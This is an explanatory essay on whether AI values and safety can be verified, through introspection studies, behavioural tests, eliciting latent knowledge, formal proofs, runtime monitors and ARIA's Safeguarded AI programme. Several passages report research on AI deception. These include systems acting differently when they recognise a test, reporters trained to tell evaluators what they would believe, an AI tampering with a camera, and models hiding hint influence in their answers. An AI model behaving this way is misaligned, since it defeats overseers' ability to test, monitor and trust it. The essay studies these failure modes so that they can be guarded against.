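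A model that writes "I value honesty" may be repeating a pattern from its training text. Even a true statement can arise this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can correctly call itself a transformer because developers trained it to, even if it doesn't inspect its own architecture. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore separate two requirements. A report is *faithful* if it matches the model's behaviour, and *grounded* if the process it describes causes the report. The flat-hunting program meets both by construction, but a network may meet both, only one or neither.

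### Why tests cannot replace the proof

Developers could instead compare a network's reports with its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines how much such tests can establish. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tests cover only some of the situations the system could meet.
- The system's behaviour can depend on cues that differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the format of a question.
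- Among the systems the developers have to consider, at least two behave alike in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Two systems with different values can produce every possible test record with the same probability. If they do, no method of scoring the records can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. Passing the tests shows only that a system is one of those that comply when tested.

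The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because the second assumption makes the third plausible and explains why running more tests of the same recognisable kind doesn't help. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and doesn't claim that tests are useless or that compliant systems are deceptive.

He illustrates it with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always marked the safe route. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut whenever it found few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

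He also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced ordinary use. With the original wording, it gave the right label every time. With reworded instructions, it was right only 15.9% of the time, mostly because two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were the same one, so the model had effectively stopped switching between them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to switch its behaviour, but not that ordinary training would teach it to.

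Making tests resemble ordinary use leaves a system less able to behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on this difference, based on how much information cues give the system about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, and the cues provide about 3% of the information needed to distinguish them with certainty, the frequency of any kind of action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. This is reassuring about common actions, but a disastrous action that never occurs in tests could still occur up to 20% of the time in ordinary use.

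### Reporting what a person would believe

Developers could also train a system to report accurately by rewarding correct answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty with this using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some form represent what really happens, so the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the network trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

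People can label the right answers only in cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter fit those labels:

- The *direct translator* turns the AI's own picture of events into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that answer.

A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. They differ when a plan fools the camera, which is when the answer matters most. Labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

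One proposed remedy rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since the simulator ignores most of that state. The research centre's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the internal state, but they still don't report what the AI represents.

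In 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the problem mathematically precise. They define an answer as honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. For a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent, honest answers are also true, so rewarding true answers seems a sensible way to train honesty. But they prove two theorems about evaluators who can't always see the truth:

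- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce a simulator, provided the method has no preference between agents that are equally good at earning the training reward.

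The second theorem doesn't show how likely a simulator is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how an agent produces its answers or that favour honest agents in some other way. No such method is known to guarantee honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one recent attempt, which trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and then prompts it to answer as if for an ideal one. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator that was absent from its training.

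These results concern facts about the world, but people who question a system can't see its values either. If raters reward self-descriptions they find believable, they train the system to give believable ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. A network may have nothing that corresponds to "fairness", and then it's unclear what an honest answer to "How much do you value fairness?" would be.

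### How well self-descriptions match behaviour

Researchers can measure how accurately a model reports its values when they have trained those values into it themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included examples of choices but not the weights. The models later reported the weights in separate conversations, where they couldn't see their earlier choices.

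The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from the models' choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so guesswork doesn't explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. But Plunkett and colleagues could train the models on correct reports only because they had chosen the weights, and nobody knows the correct reports for the values a model picks up in ordinary training.

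In a similar experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters, Atkinson and colleagues found that the model's choices became accurate long before its reports did. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was already 0.82, but the correlation between its choices and its reports was only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, without any training on reports. Testing only the early model's choices would not have shown that its reports were poor.

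*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studied preferences that nobody had deliberately instilled. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The models named the same attribute as the formula 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, since it mispredicted 20% of the choices.

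Models are much less accurate when they describe their behaviour more broadly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked nine models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. It tested three of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how well different sources predicted the situations in which each behaviour would be most common.

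| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
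| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI systems in general. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The largest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

People aren't much better than models at reporting their values accurately. *Knowing But Not Doing*, a study from January 2026, compared the values that models and people claimed with those they showed in everyday dilemmas, and found average correlations of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Models' reports of their beliefs can be much more accurate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that a single probability stated by the best models predicted their other answers more than 90% as well as a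 belief inferred from many responses.

Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can mention influences that the final answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 32.9%. Reading the reasoning therefore helps, but in 11.8% of cases neither part mentioned the hint, and a mention doesn't show that the reasoning describes the hint's effect correctly. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that how often models acknowledged hints varied widely between model families, and that they did so less often when the hint used social pressure than when it involved breaking rules.

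### Evidence from inside the network

Santos-Grueiro suggests that examining internal states could distinguish two systems that behave alike in tests but compute their answers differently. Atkinson and colleagues tried something similar with 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. They then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

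The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, the most important layer for both reporting and choosing was the 38th of 64. In the others, it was the 38th for reporting but the 49th for choosing. This suggests that the accurate reporters used some of the same stored preferences for both tasks. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the reports. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are inaccurate.

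In another method, *concept injection*, researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and ask whether the model notices anything. Some models sometimes do. Singh and colleagues tested whether such models were detecting the injection or only something unusual. They added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection, and four open models often reported an injection in those trials too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it locates it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have special access to their own states is mixed.

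Even a clear positive result would be weaker than the proof for the flat-hunting program. These experiments can find a component that influences both a choice and a report, but the proof requires that nothing else influences the ranking. A network may have a second route that matters only for inputs nobody has examined, just as the commission mattered only for some landlords. Compact proofs can turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee, but so far they have done this only for very small networks and much simpler properties.

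Developers may be able to make networks more like the program with one table. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of a smaller model, it chose well but described its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more accurate, perhaps because the preferences were then stored early enough for the later layers to put them into words. This makes accurate reports more likely, but the frozen layers could still add other preferences.

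## Extending a proof to the physical world

The proof about the flat-hunting program concerns code, which anyone can read. A proof that a machine will not hurt people also has to describe roads, weather and human bodies, which have no source code to read. This difficulty arises even in the school physics problem of stopping a car.

### A valid proof and a crashed car

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and its brakes reduce that speed by b every second. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², that is 40 m.

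Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle. Every half second, a controller either holds the speed or brakes fully. Define the margin as

m = d − v²/(2b).

The controller may hold the speed only if m is at least v/2, which is how far the car will travel before the next decision. Otherwise it brakes. If the margin is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative:

- Holding the speed for half a second uses up v/2 of the margin, and the rule allows this only when that much is available.
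- Braking leaves the margin unchanged, because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

By induction, the car always has room to stop. Engineers call a function like m a *barrier function*. It serves as a certificate because anyone can check these two conditions.

On ice, b might be only 2 m/s². The stopping distance is then 100 m, and a car that starts to brake 40 m from the obstacle, as the rule permits, hits it at about 15 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² is false on this road.

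The designers could assume a braking rate of 2 m/s² everywhere. The proof would then cover this ice, but a car with 40 m of clear road could go no faster than about 13 m/s, even in dry weather. It would still crash on worse ice, where b = 1 m/s². Assuming a lower braking rate makes the proof cover more roads but makes the car less useful, so someone has to decide how low a rate to assume.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

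Engineers can also have the car check the model's assumptions as it drives. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes *ModelPlex*, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that derives small checking programs, called runtime monitors, from a verified model and proves them correct.

One monitor checks the controller's decisions. If a neural network commands a steady 20 m/s when the obstacle is 45 m away, the margin is 5 m instead of the required 10 m, so the monitor overrides the network and brakes, much as a shield would. The other monitor compares the car's measured motion with the model's predictions. After half a second of braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s. If the car is still doing 19 m/s, which the model rules out, the monitor switches to a fallback, such as an emergency procedure.

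*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how the monitor completes the proof. Before the car is built, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from an acceptable start is safe. The monitor then checks whether the real car got from one measured state to the next by a step the model allows. If it did, the new state is safe too. This check only requires putting the car's measurements into a formula, so the car doesn't have to search for a proof on the road.

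But an alarm may come too late. On the ice, the car has travelled almost 10 m by the time the monitor compares the speeds. About 30 m remain, but stopping from 19 m/s would take 90 m. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that monitors detect such violations through their physical effects. According to the model, a fallback that steps in at once can recover, but here the model is wrong. A better design would test the grip by braking lightly while the road ahead was still clear.

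Imperfect sensors make the test uncertain. If each speed reading can be wrong by half a metre per second, a measured drop of 1.5 m/s could really be 2.5 m/s, as on a dry road, or only 0.5 m/s. A strict monitor will raise false alarms on dry roads, while a lenient one will miss some ice.

A monitor checks only the quantities in its model. If the camera fails to see a lorry, the measured distance stays large and every check passes until the collision. The monitor also can't warn of ice that the car hasn't reached. These gaps matter more when harm is slow to appear. If an AI system designs a drug that damages people's hearts after ten years, the first measurement to contradict the model may come from a hospital treating patients who have already been harmed.

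### Proofs built into machines

Tegmark and Omohundro would require proof before any powerful machine runs. They argue in *Provably safe systems* that advanced AI will find and exploit any weakness that nobody has ruled out, so only mathematical proof can keep people safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro start from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want to build this check into hardware, so that a chip would run only programs with an acceptable proof. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks each physical action against formal rules, an arrangement they call a *provable contract*. Other contracts would govern how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

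One proposal is to build hardware that operates only when given a proof of safety. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to make and release a deadly virus would then have to defeat several independent barriers. The design software would reject the virus, data-centre chips would not run uncertified software, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus would start without a proof of safety.

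Most of the programs in these machines would be ordinary code with proofs, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the workings of neural networks too messy to verify. AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them in this form. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI. The work would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

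The guarantee is weaker than a law of physics, although the paper compares the two. It says compliant hardware could no more run a forbidden program than a perpetual motion machine could exist, but the contract constrains a chip only if the factory built it as designed and nobody has altered it since. The contract also has no effect on other chips, whereas physical laws apply to every object, which is why the plan requires a global standard for powerful hardware.

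Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A system in this family has an environment model (which the paper calls a world model), a safety specification, and a *verifier* that connects the two. The definition sets a requirement for each:

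- The specification states how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee. This can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computer does more work.
- The environment model covers every future effect that is relevant to the specification, if possible by over-approximating what could happen.

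The paper allows several models at once, which helps when nobody knows the right probabilities. Suppose 1 emergency stop in 1,000 happens on ice in one model of winter driving, and 20 in 1,000 do in another. If the car crashes only on ice, the chance that an emergency stop ends in a crash is at most 2% in both models. That bound may not hold if stops on ice are more common than either model assumes.

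Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing could provide the same confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A million miles of safe driving might also stop being good evidence if human drivers got used to self-driving cars and became more aggressive around them. Their preferred precedent is bridge engineering. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped to reduce the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

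The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and how hard depends on the specification. Whether a car hits a stationary obstacle depends on only a few quantities, but almost everything is relevant to whether an AI system ever causes harm.

### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals in 2024. He supports formal verification of software, but argues that it won't provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term, because of five limitations:

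1. Proofs about physical behaviour will cover only rough approximations of it, over short periods.
2. Most of the threats that worry people are too complex to model.
3. Nobody will be able to measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
4. AI systems won't help much with the modelling until they are superintelligent, which would be too late.
5. Nobody can rely on a proof about a physical machine without inspecting the machine thoroughly and continually.

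Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. They did not prove anything about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failures from 50 missions in 100 to 40.

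His second example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed for such a simulation are also far out of reach. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, finished in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would need over a million petabytes.

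Even with such a proof, a buyer would need to know that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine it runs on.

### A harmless request to somebody else's server

One reader of Dickson's critique, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, thought the problem was severe even without biology. A programmer can prove that a program never writes past the end of an array, or never runs two motors against each other. But suppose an old version of MySQL has an unknown bug that a certain series of ordinary requests will trigger. How could anyone prove that an AI agent will never send those requests to some server on the internet?

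A specification can't refer to a bug that nobody knows about. It could forbid the agent from affecting anything outside itself, but then the agent would be useless. If it instead forbade damage to any other system, the environment model would have to contain the code of every system the agent might reach.

In October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A proof written in September that an agent's requests were harmless to those websites would have had to assume that PHP worked as intended, so its model of the world would have missed these flaws.

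The best answer is to verify the server instead. Its owner knows its code and can try to prove that no series of requests will corrupt it, whoever sends them. Omohundro recommends this approach for infrastructure in general. It would protect every verified server from every agent, but nearly all servers are currently unverified. Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous and says it may involve great loss of life.

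### Which limitations survive

Omohundro replies mainly that he and Tegmark meant something much narrower than Dickson supposed. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Checking a sequence against the list doesn't require simulating a human body. Dickson's reading was understandable, though, since *Provably safe systems* says that AI would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Under the narrower proposal, the board judges whether a sequence is safe, and the proof covers only whether the machine keeps to the list. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and still meet its specification.

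The second limitation therefore applies to broad specifications but not to many narrow ones. Misinformation is hard to prevent even with a narrow specification. A real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a list of permitted pictures wouldn't help.

Another reply is that guarantees can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, so they don't demand certainty, although Dickson writes that advocates mostly hope for failure rates of zero. A probabilistic guarantee still depends on a model. The 2% bound for winter driving is only as good as the two estimates behind it, and it fails if someone who wants the car to crash waits for ice.

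Omohundro also disputes the claim that science lacks complete rules for the physical world. He says the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models at higher levels. A reader replied that nobody derives those higher-level models from the fundamental laws. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not, in practice, work out how it freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, nobody can tell from them alone how much grip the next stretch of road will provide.

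Omohundro has a stronger argument against the words "rough" and "short" in the first limitation. The world has about five million bridges, and many have stood for centuries. Engineers follow design rules based on equations and tables of materials, and a proof checker could confirm that a new design follows them. Another reader objected that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make it fall could follow every rule and still build in a weakness that the rules don't cover. Bridges show that a simplified model can support reliable predictions for a long time, but they provide little evidence about designs from an untrusted AI system, which are the ones Omohundro most wants to check.

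The two sides also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck it, killing six people. One reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is impossibly large in a model at the level of basic physics, and trivial on a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures and said the aim was to bound their probability and limit the damage. The first limitation therefore still applies in a weaker form, because proofs will never be about the world itself, although a careful model can make them useful for decades.

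The third limitation is the weakest of the five, because a proof can use an over-approximation, which needs far less data than an exact prediction. The car's controller needs only a figure for b that the real brakes always match or exceed, not the tyre temperature or road texture. Finding a reliable lower limit may be difficult, but it takes much less data than mapping a brain.

The fourth is now partly out of date. AI systems write many proofs about small programs, as Dickson thought likely. He was more doubtful that they would help to build models and specifications, and there is still little evidence on that.

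The fifth limitation still applies almost in full. Advocates propose chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, and records that trace every component back to the factory. Both would make inspection easier, but people would have to trust the sensors and the factory instead.

### What the research has produced

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out research priorities in AI safety, following an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concludes that, with current models and methods, quantitative and formal verification can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may change that. It describes verification as more promising for the things around a model, such as the code it writes and the measures that contain it. Supporters of formal verification helped produce the document, with Tegmark, Russell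 and Bengio on the planning committee and Dalrymple among the contributors.

The largest test of the approach so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in power grids, clinical trials and similar settings under mathematical guarantees. A *gatekeeper* would check the AI's proposals against a formal model before anyone acted on them. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

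The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

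Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA says that events have disproved this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, whether or not developers adopt its methods.

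The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA funded 22 teams to develop the theory, aiming for a single document that defines formal languages for environment models, specifications and certificates. The most concrete product that ARIA describes is a library of mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. To build it, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. This lends some support to Dickson's fourth limitation, since much of the knowledge the models needed was in people's heads. The team is now working with companies to test applications, but ARIA's account includes no physical system that already operates under the kind of guarantee the programme first promised.

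By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android phones. The funding call was still open that autumn, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. A good precedent is an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. Those proofs protected the helicopter's computers from intruders but did not cover its flight.

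Ammann is still working on physical systems. Her plan describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. She accepts that finding an ordinary proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be feasible. Instead, AI systems would train a second network to act as the certificate, as m does for the braking car, and a small trusted program would check it. She also lists Dickson's fifth problem as an open question, because people who didn't produce a proof need a reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. The programme ends in 2027, and she has not yet decided whether to hold another call for funding applications before then.
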